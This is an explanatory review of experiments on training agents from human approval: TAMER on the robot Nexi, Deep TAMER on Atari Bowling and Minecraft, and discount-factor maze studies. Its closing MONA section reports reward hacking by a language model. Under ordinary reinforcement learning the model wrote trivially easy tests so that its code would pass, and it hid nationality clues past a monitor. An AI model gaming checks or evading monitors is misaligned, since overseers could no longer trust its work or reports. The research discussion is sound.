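In all of these games, the trainer and the agent observe the same game, but a robot has to sense its surroundings and can make errors in doing so. When Knox, Stone and Breazeal trained the robot Nexi in 2013, infrared motion-capture cameras tracked Nexi and an object that the trainer moved around the floor. Nexi used this data to compute the object's distance and direction. It could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still.

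Nexi's model predicted the reward for an action without using weights, by finding the most similar situations in which the robot had taken that action before and averaging the rewards it had received. The number of situations it averaged was the square root of the number on record, rounded down, so with 25 examples it used 5. A single mistaken key press therefore mattered less as examples accumulated. The model also shrank each reward towards zero according to how much its situation differed from the current one, so that one early punishment would not make Nexi avoid an action in every situation.

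With this one algorithm, Knox and colleagues taught Nexi five behaviours:

| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Active training (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, approach and stop just in front of it | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 |
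| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind it, as if repelled | 7.3 |

Only the trainer's signals and the object's movements differed between sessions. The study therefore shows that a trainer can choose what the agent learns, at least for simple movements. The Tetris and mountain-car experiments could not show this.

Many sessions failed before these five succeeded. Nexi learned to go to the object early on, but then the trainer kept running into trouble, most often because the object had moved out of the cameras' range. Nexi went on using the last position it had recorded, and the trainer did not know. Suppose that the last recorded position was to Nexi's left and the trainer has since carried the object round to the right. If Nexi turns right and the trainer rewards it, the model learns to turn right when the object is on the left. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded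 whenever the cameras lost the object, and the other four behaviours then succeeded in consecutive sessions. Nearly all the failures had a cause of this kind, where the trainer was judging a situation or an action that differed from the one the robot had recorded. (The delay before Nexi visibly changed its movement was the other main cause.)

The later behaviours also took much less time to teach, but this doesn't measure how much the alarm helped, because by then the trainer had half a day more experience and was using what seemed to be a better teaching strategy.

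The only trainer was Knox, who had developed TAMER. Knox's results show that approval and disapproval alone can teach a real robot several behaviours, most of them in under ten minutes of active training. They are weak evidence of how often other people would succeed, and Knox was probably also unusually good at working out why a session was going wrong. The paper gives training times, videos and maps of the predicted rewards, but no score for how well Nexi performed and no comparison with another method. Nexi also did not have to recognize the object with its own sensors, which would be a much harder problem outside a laboratory full of cameras.

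### Do people go easier on a cute robot?

A robot's appearance may also affect the feedback people give it. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in a target area. In some recordings, a tablet on the robot displayed a cute face with large, low-set eyes, and in others a plainer face with small, high-set eyes. Participants pressed one key for good and another for bad. On average, they gave the cute robot 2.65 positive signals for every negative one and the plain robot 1.71, although half the recordings they saw of each robot were failures. With so few participants, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061 in a one-sided test).

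Giving every action the same bonus would not change a myopic agent's choices, so any harm would come from people praising failures or being too kind to punish an action the agent should abandon.

To correct for this, Eggers and colleagues modified TAMER to check the trainer's signals against a coded reward. If the trainer praises too many poor actions, the modified version randomly turns some of the praise into punishment. They tested it in a simulated grid world with preset proportions of positive feedback. When two-thirds of the feedback was positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18. The modified version did better but still scored below zero after ten episodes.

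The correction needs a coded reward to identify the poor actions, but TAMER is meant for tasks without one, and where one exists the agent could learn from it directly. The participants' key presses also never trained the arm, so the pilot did not test whether a cute robot would learn worse behaviour from its trainers.

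## Deep TAMER: learning from screen images

In the Tetris, mountain-car and Nexi experiments, someone had reduced the task to a few useful measurements before training began. A camera or a game screen supplies only pixels, and Warnell and colleagues used only pixels as Deep TAMER's input when they tested it on Bowling. The agent sees the two most recent screens in greyscale, because a single still image doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Each screen is 160 pixels wide and 160 high, so the input is 2 × 160 × 160 = 51,200 numbers, compared with 21 for the first Tetris agents.

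### Why a linear model fails on pixels

In a linear model, what one pixel adds to the prediction can't depend on any other pixel. Suppose one pin is still standing, either high or low on the screen, and the trainer approves of releasing the ball only when the bowler is level with it:

| Bowler | Pin | Signal for releasing the ball |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | +1 |
| Low | Low | +1 |
| High | Low | −1 |
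| Low | High | −1 |

In a linear model, the predictions for the top two rows must add up to the same total as those for the bottom two, because each pair contains every position of the bowler and the pin exactly once. But the trainer's signals add up to +2 for the top pair and −2 for the bottom pair. The closest fit predicts 0 in all four cases, so the model learns nothing about when to release the ball.

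A linear model also generalizes badly across the screen. If the ball appears a few pixels higher, it covers different pixels, and what the model learned about the old ones doesn't carry over. A Tetris measurement such as the number of holes avoids this problem because it counts holes the same way wherever they are. A linear model on pixels also needs separate weights for each of Bowling's four actions, for a total of 204,800 weights.

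A neural network can represent the pattern in the table because units in its middle layers can respond to combinations such as "bowler high and pin high". But getting enough data to fit the network is difficult. The part of Deep TAMER's network that processes images has 76,035 weights, and a 15-minute session produces only about 1,000 signals, so the network could match the signals on its training screens and still predict badly on new ones.

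### Compressing the screen before training starts

Warnell and colleagues therefore fit most of the network before the trainer gives any feedback, using images alone. They collect screens from an agent playing at random in a simulator and train an *autoencoder* on them. Its encoder compresses the 51,200 numbers to 100, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of the original screens from those 100. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The encoder is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can detect a ball in many positions.

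They then discard the decoder and freeze the encoder. During live training, the 100 numbers go into two layers of 16 units each, followed by one output per action: do nothing, up, down and bowl. Each output is the predicted human reward for that action. A signal about "up" changes the weights of the "up" output and of the two layers that all the actions share, but not those of the other outputs. These layers and outputs have about 1,950 weights, roughly a fortieth of the whole network, so far fewer weights have to be learned from the trainer's signals.

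However, the trainer's signals can't change what the encoder keeps. The encoder learned to rebuild pixels, and the pixels that matter most to the trainer may be very few. If the ball covers 20 of the 25,600 pixels in a frame, an encoder that left it out would get less than 0.1% of the frame wrong. Random play may also contain few of the situations that a skilled player reaches. The results on Bowling show that the encoder kept enough relevant detail for that game, but on another game it might lose something that the trainer cares about.

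Warnell and colleagues point out that Deep TAMER needs no simulator while the person is training it, whereas a contemporary method that learned from pairwise comparisons needed about 10 million simulated steps during that time. But Deep TAMER needs a supply of images beforehand. Collecting them for a robot would mean recording it moving at random, which may be slow or unsafe.

### Using each signal more than once

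The original TAMER algorithm updates its model when a signal arrives and then discards the signal. Deep TAMER stores every signal, with the recent steps it might apply to, in a *feedback replay buffer*. It updates the network once for each new signal, so the trainer soon sees an effect, and once every 10 steps using signals drawn at random from the buffer.

Suppose a session has just begun and signals arrive at steps 25, 50, 75 and 100. At steps 10 and 20 the buffer is empty, so the agent skips the scheduled update. At step 25 it updates on the first signal, paired with nearly all the steps so far, and at steps 30 and 40 it learns from the same signal again. At step 50 it makes two updates, one on the new signal and one on a sample from the buffer. By step 100 it has made four updates on new signals and eight from the buffer. In each later stretch of 100 steps, which lasts five seconds, it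 makes about four and ten. Over 15 minutes this comes to at least 2,500 updates, while the original algorithm would make one per signal. (Deep reinforcement learning agents also use replay buffers, but mainly to keep learning stable. Here the purpose is to make up for scarce feedback.)

The buffer also weakens TAMER's emphasis on recent signals, which was meant to help the agent follow a trainer whose standards rise. Deep TAMER never deletes signals, so after 1,000 of them the latest 100 make up only a tenth of the buffer. If the trainer approved of a mediocre throw in the third minute and disapproves of it in the twelfth, the agent keeps training on the earlier approval. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a later method for live feedback, allows for changing standards by comparing signals only within the same short period.

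### The Bowling experiment

Bowling follows the rules of ten-pin bowling, except that there are no extra balls after the tenth frame, so the maximum score is 270. Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each person first played two games and practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, during which they could ask the experimenter questions. The experimenter then reset the agent, and the person trained it for 15 minutes. Nine people also trained agents with the original linear TAMER, using the same pixel input and procedure.

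On average, the Deep TAMER agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end of the session. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers, and the other three played about as well as theirs. The linear agents learned nothing useful. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) reports an average score of about 180 for Deep TAMER and a best score of about 200.

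Warnell and colleagues also ran Double DQN and A3C, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from the game's score. Neither learned to play in 15 minutes. That is a short test for algorithms that normally train for days, but in published results several such algorithms scored only 35 to 70 even after full training. Deep TAMER also beat the previous best published method for Bowling, which learned from human demonstrations.

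Warnell and colleagues infer from this last result that feedback works better than demonstration when a task is hard to perform but easy to judge. This is plausible, and it would explain why demonstration did better in the pilot study on mountain car and cart pole, which are easy to perform. But the demonstration score for Bowling came from another group's paper, which used different people and a different algorithm. A direct test would have the same people teach Bowling by feedback and by demonstration.

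Warnell and colleagues also present the result as evidence that TAMER can create agents with "*super-human* performance". That claim seems too strong. The trainers' scores are averages of two games each, played before they had much practice, and the professional's score is one tester's average. An agent that scores 180 out of 270 plays Bowling better than these people did, but a better human player could score much higher.

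### What made the difference?

Deep TAMER works much better than linear TAMER on pixels, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the system is responsible. Deep TAMER has a pre-trained encoder, a non-linear model, a replay buffer and a different loss, and the linear version has none of these. The paper doesn't test a version without the encoder or one without the buffer. Testing a linear model on the encoder's 100 numbers, with the same buffer, would have been especially useful for showing whether the agent needs the two small layers.

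Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, came close to running this experiment with a different algorithm, COACH, which adjusts the policy directly and has no reward model. In Minecraft, a linear version of COACH on top of a pre-trained encoder failed to generalize even on a simple navigation task. This suggests that good image features are not enough for a linear model. However, their successful version of COACH also had a replay buffer and another change that made it respond faster to feedback, so the causes are again hard to separate.

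Warnell and colleagues did vary one part of Deep TAMER, the assumed delay. With eight more trainers, they replaced the uniform window of 0.2 to 4 seconds with a distribution from the original TAMER work, which has an average delay of about 0.56 seconds, and the agents did worse. This is probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so they usually responded 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The shorter distribution gives less than 1% of its weight to actions more than 2 seconds old, while the uniform one gives them about 53%. The result supports the wide window for Bowling and is evidence that a badly wrong delay can do real harm.

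Warnell and colleagues chose the remaining settings by intuition, because live training data are hard to collect. They give the same reason for testing only one game.

### What later agents score on Bowling

The comparison with reinforcement learning soon went out of date. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) lists Bowling scores of 219.5 for the agent R2D2 and 260 for MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it. *Agent57* (2020) reports 251 for its own agent, against 161 for an average human and 23 for random play. All three agents learn from the game's score, without a trainer.

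But they need far more play. The table gives scores after different amounts of training, taken from *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025), *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). The third column converts frames to playing time at the console's normal 60 frames per second.

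| Agent | Frames | Playing time | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 10 million | 46 hours | 101 | *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* |
| DreamerV3 | 200 million | 39 days | 250 | Clark and colleagues |
| MEME | 200 million | 39 days | 265 | Clark and colleagues |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 39 days | 43 | Clark and colleagues |
| BTR with RISE | 200 million | 39 days | 31 | Clark and colleagues |
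| Agent57 | 1 billion | 193 days | 34 | *Human-level Atari 200x faster* |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 48 years | 240 | *Human-level Atari 200x faster* |

Test conditions differed slightly between these papers, so small differences in score mean little. But DreamerV3 scored 101 after 46 hours of play, well below the roughly 180 that Deep TAMER reached in a 15-minute session. Deep TAMER's final score is now unremarkable, though its speed still stands out. That speed matters less in simulation, where extra play is easier to get than a person's time. On a real robot, extra play could easily be harder to get.

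The table also shows that Bowling is an odd game to rank algorithms by. RISE gives an agent a memory of earlier frames, and it made BTR, a strong agent that runs on a desktop computer, about a third better across Atari games. But on Bowling, adding RISE lowered BTR's score from 47 to 31. *MiniZero* (2023), a reimplementation of MuZero, reached only 54 to 57, about a fifth of the original's score. Agents seem either to find a good way of bowling or to miss it, so failure on this game is weak evidence of how capable an algorithm is elsewhere.

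### How much depends on Bowling?

Xiao and colleagues explain part of why the game is hard for agents that learn from its score. An agent that knocks down all the pins with one ball gets no points for it until the end of the next turn, when they are added to that turn's points, so the algorithm can easily credit the wrong throw. A human trainer sees the pins fall and responds within seconds. Warnell and colleagues therefore chose a game where people can give feedback unusually easily and the coded reward is unusually misleading.

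Bowling also suits a myopic agent. Each ball takes only a few decisions, and its result appears seconds later, usually within the delay window, so the trainer can reward good results without judging moves by their distant consequences. A bad throw has little effect on later throws, apart from the bonus for strikes and spares, whereas a wrong turn in a maze changes every decision after it. A bowling agent that makes each throw as good as possible will therefore get close to the best total score without looking ahead.

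Zhang and colleagues at Duke University later made the shortness of the task explicit by building a version of Bowling in which the agent makes one decision per ball. The decision consists of three numbers, which set the ball's starting position, how far it rolls before it turns, and the direction of the turn. In *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), 50 recruited volunteers with no training in the method, compared with the original nine trainers, taught agents this game and two maze games, one about finding a treasure and the other about catching an opponent who hides.

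The actions in these games are continuous, so the agent can't run every option through the reward model and pick the best. Zhang and colleagues added another network that learns to output the action with the highest predicted signal. After five minutes of Bowling, which has a maximum score of 100, agents trained by the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests scored about 10 points more than standard reinforcement learning agents. Deep TAMER learned faster than the standard agents in the treasure game but did no better in hide-and-seek, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that it has difficulty with more complex tasks.

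*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, reports a comparison less favourable to Deep TAMER. Its method did about as well as Deep TAMER on Bowling, but its success rate on the mazes was up to 40 percentage points higher, averaged over all 50 trainers. This fits the idea that Bowling is too easy to expose Deep TAMER's weaknesses. It doesn't prove that long decision sequences cause them, because the two methods differed in several other ways. For example, GUIDE's trainers gave a continuous rating by moving a mouse, and its agent could also learn from the environmental reward, such as the reward for finding the treasure.

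These experiments also don't test the original Deep TAMER exactly. In *CREW*, Zhang and colleagues describe an ordinary three-layer image encoder and don't describe any pre-training, so the agent may have had to learn both to interpret images and to choose actions from 10 minutes of signals. The modest success on Bowling suggests that pre-training isn't essential for a game this simple. The lack of pre-training may partly explain the weaker results in the mazes.

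### Navigation in Minecraft

Arumugam and colleagues stayed closer to the original design. They trained an autoencoder on 10,000 images from random play in Minecraft, froze the encoder and put a small network on top. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right in a square room. Only two of the researchers trained the agent. They had developed a competing algorithm, so they had more practice with that kind of feedback than an ordinary user would.

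In one task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of the room. Deep TAMER learned this within a few episodes and then reached the block consistently, which shows that the method can work outside Bowling. However, it needed many feedback signals before its behaviour visibly changed.

Deep TAMER did worse on the other task, which was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. It stopped often on its way around, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. It also got stuck alternating between left and right turns. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to overlapping delay windows, which credited the same signals to both kinds of turn. Windows overlap in Bowling too, but there the agent can spin each ball only once, whereas in an open room it can keep alternating turns indefinitely.

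The patrol task had only three trials, and the researchers tuned the settings informally. Still, the results agree with those from the maze. Deep TAMER has worked best where the result of a good decision appears within seconds, and less well where the agent has to keep up a pattern of behaviour or find its way through a changing scene.

### Extensions for wrong signals and added reward

If a trainer presses the wrong key, Deep TAMER stores the signal in its replay buffer and may learn from it many times. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) describes a version called CANDERE-TAMER that tries to detect wrong signals and correct for them, starting from a small set of signals known to be right. When 30% of the feedback was wrong, CANDERE-TAMER still learned the task, while ordinary Deep TAMER's performance dropped sharply. At 40%, CANDERE-TAMER did much worse but still outperformed Deep TAMER. The researchers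 left a study with human subjects for later. A real trainer's mistakes probably cluster in confusing situations, which would make them harder to detect than errors spread evenly.

Bahrpeyma classes Deep TAMER as "reward replacement" because it uses predicted human reward in place of the task's own. In FRESH, another extension, Xiao and colleagues instead add predicted human reward to the game's score. People label recorded play as good or bad, a group of networks learns to predict the labels, and the agent receives a bonus when those networks are confident enough in their prediction. The agent averaged 187 on Bowling, close to the figure for Deep TAMER, so including the game's score may have helped little there. Nearly all the benefit of the labels came from those on actions. With labels on states alone, the agent didn't learn to play well, much as Knox and colleagues had found when they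 modelled human reward as a function of the state.

Unlike Deep TAMER, FRESH is vulnerable to positive circuits. Early in training, its agent could collect the bonus by repeating a cycle instead of playing the game. Xiao and colleagues countered this with a penalty whenever the screen hardly changed from one step to the next.

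## Experiments that vary how far ahead the agent looks

A far-sighted agent can get trapped in a loop of behaviour whose total predicted reward is above zero, so it matters that nearly all trainers give more positive reward than negative. Knox and Stone added up each trainer's positive and negative reward in 46 earlier training sessions, 27 on Tetris and 19 on mountain car. The positive total was larger for 45 trainers, and the two totals were equal for the other. Good play by the agents doesn't explain this, because eight Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines per game, and in many cases not even one. In Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst.

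Designers of earlier systems that learned from people had already chosen lower values of γ than usual, apparently without noticing that others were doing the same. With coded reward, γ is rarely below 0.9. Of six earlier projects, Cobot used 0.7, the kitchen agent and one other used 0.75, and two used 0.9. The sixth, a controller for a prosthetic arm, used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so reward one second (200 steps) ahead counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its full value.

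*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* reports six experiments on whether such low values are justified. Five had already appeared in conference papers, including three in Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), so these publications share one set of data.

### An agent that plans well enough to test γ

If an agent with a high γ fails, the cause could be the high γ or bad planning. VI-TAMER was built to rule out bad planning. While it learns its reward model, a second process keeps recalculating the value of every state. For each action, this process adds the predicted reward to γ times the value of the next state, and it takes the largest sum as the state's value. With γ = 0, VI-TAMER chooses the same actions as a TAMER agent would.

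The agent has to know where each action leads, so Knox and Stone gave it a map of the test maze. The maze has 30 squares with four possible moves in each, and VI-TAMER makes about 4,800 updates between moves. When the trainer's signals change the reward model, the plan reflects the change within a few steps. Knox and Stone can therefore attribute differences between groups of trainers to γ.

### Nineteen recorded trainers at fifteen values of γ

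The first experiment reused the recordings of the 19 people who had trained mountain-car agents for the original study. Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to each and then left the models unchanged. An agent learned from each model at 15 values of γ between 0 and 1. The agent used a version of Sarsa(λ) that searched up to three steps ahead, rather than VI-TAMER. It made 4,000 attempts at the hill, each limited to 400 steps, and its score was its average over the last 500 attempts.

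At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, meaning the car never reached the top in those 500 attempts. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 of the 19 models, the agent also collected more predicted reward at every value of γ that led to complete failure than at any value that did not. So the agents that failed at the task were succeeding at the objective the designer had given them.

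Knox and Stone watched the agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and all five kept driving around roughly the same circuit until time ran out. The agents had performed well at first, for longer with some models than with others, and then quickly dropped to the worst score. One would expect this if an agent kept reaching the top until it discovered a loop that gave more reward.

However, the trainers in these recordings had all taught agents with γ = 0. Such an agent responds best to steady approval of each good move, which also creates positive circuits. If the agent had been planning ahead, the trainers might have noticed it circling and changed their signals, but the recordings can't show whether they would have. Using recordings does keep each reward model the same at every γ, so a change in behaviour can't come from the trainer.

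### Live training in a maze

To see how trainers adapt, Knox and Stone recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned each to an agent with γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The trainers had to teach a simulated robot called Kermitbot to find water as fast as possible in the 30-square maze, where the shortest route took 19 moves, or about 15 seconds. They watched video instructions, steered the robot themselves and had a practice session, but chose their own way of rewarding it. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

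Of the 50 people recruited, 42 remained after Knox and Stone removed those with faulty records or almost no feedback. Success fell as γ rose. Knox and Stone give the success rates as a chart, but the results of their significance tests fit only one set of counts:

| γ | Agents that reached the water five times | Compared with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 7 of 8 | p = 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 5 of 10 | p = 0.03 |
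| 1 | 1 of 7 | p = 0.0006 |

They report no such test for γ = 0.99, where the method worked for only a few trainers.

The removals probably don't explain the pattern. Six of the eight people removed had been training agents with γ = 0.99 or 1. If some of them had stopped sending signals because the robot wasn't responding, leaving them out would make a high γ look better than it was.

In each group, the agents that never reached the water were the ones whose trainers had given the highest ratio of positive to negative reward. The higher γ was, the lower the ratio at which agents began to fail. Trainers also seem to have adapted. All those with a γ = 0 agent gave mostly positive reward, while most of those with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. One trainer with a γ = 0.9 agent wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. This was a good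 diagnosis, because a far-sighted agent that gets negative reward at every step will try to end the episode as soon as possible, and in this maze it could only do that by reaching the water. Few people would think to train a robot this way, since it means punishing it even when it does the right thing.

Because the maze has so few squares, Knox and Stone could check each trainer's reward model for positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3%. (Knox and Stone gave the same count in 2012. The later article's summary says 86.6%, and the 2013 paper says 66.7%, which is actually the proportion of trainers who gave mostly positive reward.) About half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward had also created a circuit. Mostly negative reward can still produce one because a circuit can be very short. When the agent walks into a wall, it stays where it is, so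 if the model predicts even a small positive reward for that move, the agent can collect it forever.

### Letting reward continue after the goal

The results so far favour a low γ. But the agent avoids the goal only because reaching it ends the reward, so another solution is to stop treating the goal as the end. Knox and Stone did this by making the maze a continuing task. The robot still went back to the start when it reached the water, but its return now included the reward from all later trips.

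In the earlier example of an agent circling near a goal, with γ = 0.99, circling forever was worth 20, while a path with ten steps at 0.5 and a final reward of 1 was worth about 5.7. If the agent can repeat the path indefinitely, the path is worth about 54. The trainer no longer has to avoid creating positive circuits, as long as the right route earns more reward per step than any other loop.

Knox and Stone recruited 25 people for each of five values of γ and kept 107 of the 125. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times within 300 moves, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The four groups with γ below 1 did not differ significantly. Lower success at γ = 1 was expected, because every positive circuit has an infinite return and the agent has no basis for preferring a good one. The difference between γ = 1 and γ = 0.99 was only marginally significant (p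 = 0.057).

Trainers who gave a lot of positive reward were no longer at a disadvantage. At γ = 0.9 and below, the more successful agents received a higher proportion of positive reward, as one would normally expect. Knox and Stone describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first time an agent successfully learned from human reward while giving substantial weight to future reward.

### What the far-sighted agents had learned

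If γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 perform about equally well in a continuing task, the extra work of planning needs another justification. Knox and Stone looked for one by testing the successful agents in situations they had not been trained for.

Knox and Stone first started each agent from ten squares that were not on the best route. Some agents might never have visited these squares during training, so their trainers might never have judged a move there. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water within 100 moves from all ten squares. Agents with lower γ did this less reliably. Knox and Stone point out that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because agents with different values of γ may have explored these squares to different degrees during training.

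In the other, harder test, Knox and Stone blocked the best route with an obstacle two squares below the water and again gave each agent 100 moves.

| γ | Successful agents that found another way |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

This fits the argument that a myopic agent learns a policy but not the goal it serves. But even at γ = 0.99, 10 of the 19 agents had apparently not learned well enough that the water was valuable. A likely reason is that some trainers' rewards fully specified the route but not its purpose. Several trainers reported using a strategy like giving +1 for every step along the right route and −1 for every other step. A high γ therefore allows an agent to learn the goal only if the trainer communicates it.

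These tests are the best evidence against making every agent that learns from human reward myopic. No experiment here tested whether a far-sighted agent can also find better behaviour than its trainer had in mind. The agents had a complete map to plan with, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar building would have to make its own.

### When the agent plans only near where it is

VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every square because there are only 30. In a large task, an agent has to choose which states to update, and many algorithms mostly update those the agent could reach soon. Knox and Stone built a version called aVI-TAMER to test the effect of this. Before each move, it simulates many paths of up to 40 steps from its current square, using a search method from programs that play Go. It therefore updates nearby squares many times and distant ones rarely or never.

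In the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, aVI-TAMER did much worse than VI-TAMER. Its median agent took 250 moves to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Significantly fewer of its agents reached the water ten times within 450 moves (p = 0.0001).

Knox and Stone again blame the trainers' mostly positive reward, this time in combination with the starting values. Every square starts with a value of 0. Positive reward soon raises the values of the squares around the agent, while distant squares stay at 0 because the agent hasn't updated them. The agent stays in the familiar area because the values there are higher, and further updates raise them even more. The trainer can't make the squares near the water more attractive, because the agent never goes there to be rewarded.

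This explanation is plausible, and maps of the learned values support it. In the examples Knox and Stone show, many squares far from the agent still had their starting value. aVI-TAMER also made fewer updates per move, a median of 589 compared with 4,800, but that probably matters less, because with four possible moves from each square, four times as many updates would extend the agent's search by less than one move in every direction.

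One possible remedy is to start with higher values for unknown squares, so that the agent moves toward them. But if the values are too high, the agent will explore the whole maze before it follows its trainer's signals, and it will seem to the trainer not to be learning. Starting from an estimate of the average reward might be a reasonable compromise, but Knox and Stone did not test this.

For aVI-TAMER, turning the maze into a continuing task made no clear difference to overall success, but it may have made good behaviour more stable. Among agents that took the shortest route during their first five trips, 4 of 11 later fell back to a worse one in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version (p = 0.09).

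The benefit was larger with the recorded mountain-car models. When Knox and Stone repeated that experiment as a continuing task, the agents did better than before at every γ of 0.3 or more, and at γ = 0.99 they took an average of 153 fewer steps per attempt. They still did badly above γ = 0.9, probably because the Sarsa(λ) agent also updated only states it had visited. The best average score, at γ = 0.7, was 8.4 steps better than the score at γ = 0. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.25), but the trainers had given their signals to myopic agents, which should have favoured γ = 0.

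### Adding a way to fail

In the last experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the water was. Falling into it sent the robot back to the start and, in the episodic version, ended the episode. Like the ledge in the earlier example, the pit meant that punishing every move no longer worked. All agents had γ = 0.99, and 59 trainers taught either VI-TAMER or aVI-TAMER in either the episodic or the continuing version.

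VI-TAMER in the continuing maze again did best. Far more of its agents reached the water ten times than with VI-TAMER in the episodic maze (p < 0.0001). Its advantage over aVI-TAMER was smaller than before. Its agents found the water sooner than aVI-TAMER's (p = 0.026), but the number that reached it ten times did not differ significantly (p = 0.26).

In the episodic maze, however, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one (p = 0.037). Knox and Stone suspect that aVI-TAMER was less able to find the positive circuits that its objective favoured, so it reached the water more often. If so, testing with a weak planner can make a bad objective look acceptable, and the problem will appear only when someone improves the planner.

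### Which γ should a designer choose?

If a trainer might want to teach an agent to reach a goal, Knox and Stone recommend making the agent myopic or having it treat the task as continuing. For present applications they favour the myopic agent, because most real tasks are too large to plan over completely. For research they favour far-sighted agents in continuing tasks, where they expect the greatest gains.

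The evidence supports the first choice for episodic tasks better than it supports the exact value γ = 0. An agent with γ = 0.7 did nearly as well in the episodic maze and at least as well in the continuing mountain-car experiment. Using human reward with the high γ that is standard for coded reward clearly failed. All the live experiments used much the same small maze and the same two keys. As Knox and Stone acknowledge, a different interface, set of instructions or task might change the results.

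### MONA and language models

Developers who train a language model to work in several steps must also decide whether an early step gets credit for reward that arrives later, and in MONA it gets none. The idea is close to one that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014, which Farquhar and colleagues cite as having a similar aim. Christiano's "approval-directed agent" takes the action it estimates an overseer would rate most highly after careful thought. A later essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, describes the hope that such an agent would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to.

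Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both so that only the horizon differed. In two of the experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, completed a task in two steps. In the coding task, it first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, not on how thorough they were. The reward for the second depended on whether the program passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. It got a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower reward but wrote better programs.

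In the loan task, a model that ignored nationality could decide correctly about 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning did better than 70% by hiding clues to the applicant's nationality in the summary, while MONA stayed close to 70%. A monitor was supposed to penalize any mention of nationality, but the results were similar in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty. The task is therefore good evidence about the effect of how far ahead the agent looks, but weaker evidence about models learning to evade a monitor. An experiment in which two agents bid in auctions was inconclusive because ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

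In the grid world with the camera, the researchers varied both the horizon and the accuracy of the approval. When they made the approval noisier, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. This result, like the one with γ = 0.7 on mountain car, shows that complete myopia isn't always best when the signals are imperfect.

Like TAMER, MONA relies on whoever gives the signal to judge an action's future effects, but MONA's approval must not depend on the actual outcome, which a TAMER trainer usually sees. MONA can also include a programmed reward for the current step. In these experiments, it trained the language model's behaviour directly instead of predicting the reward for each possible action and choosing the highest. The approval came from other language models or from a formula, so the experiments didn't test how well people would provide it.

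MONA has the drawbacks of myopia already described, including that it does not prevent tricks that fit within one step. In the coding task, for example, the model could still write a program that stores the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring is enough.

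*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the ways to prevent deception by AI agents, but the follow-up experiments have been small or indirect. Heath ran most settings only once and took the figures for ordinary reinforcement learning from the original project's released data, so that work is not an independent replication. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) did not test MONA, but found the same split as the mountain-car recordings. Training language-model agents on reward in small grid worlds raised the reward they could observe but did not improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes worsened it.

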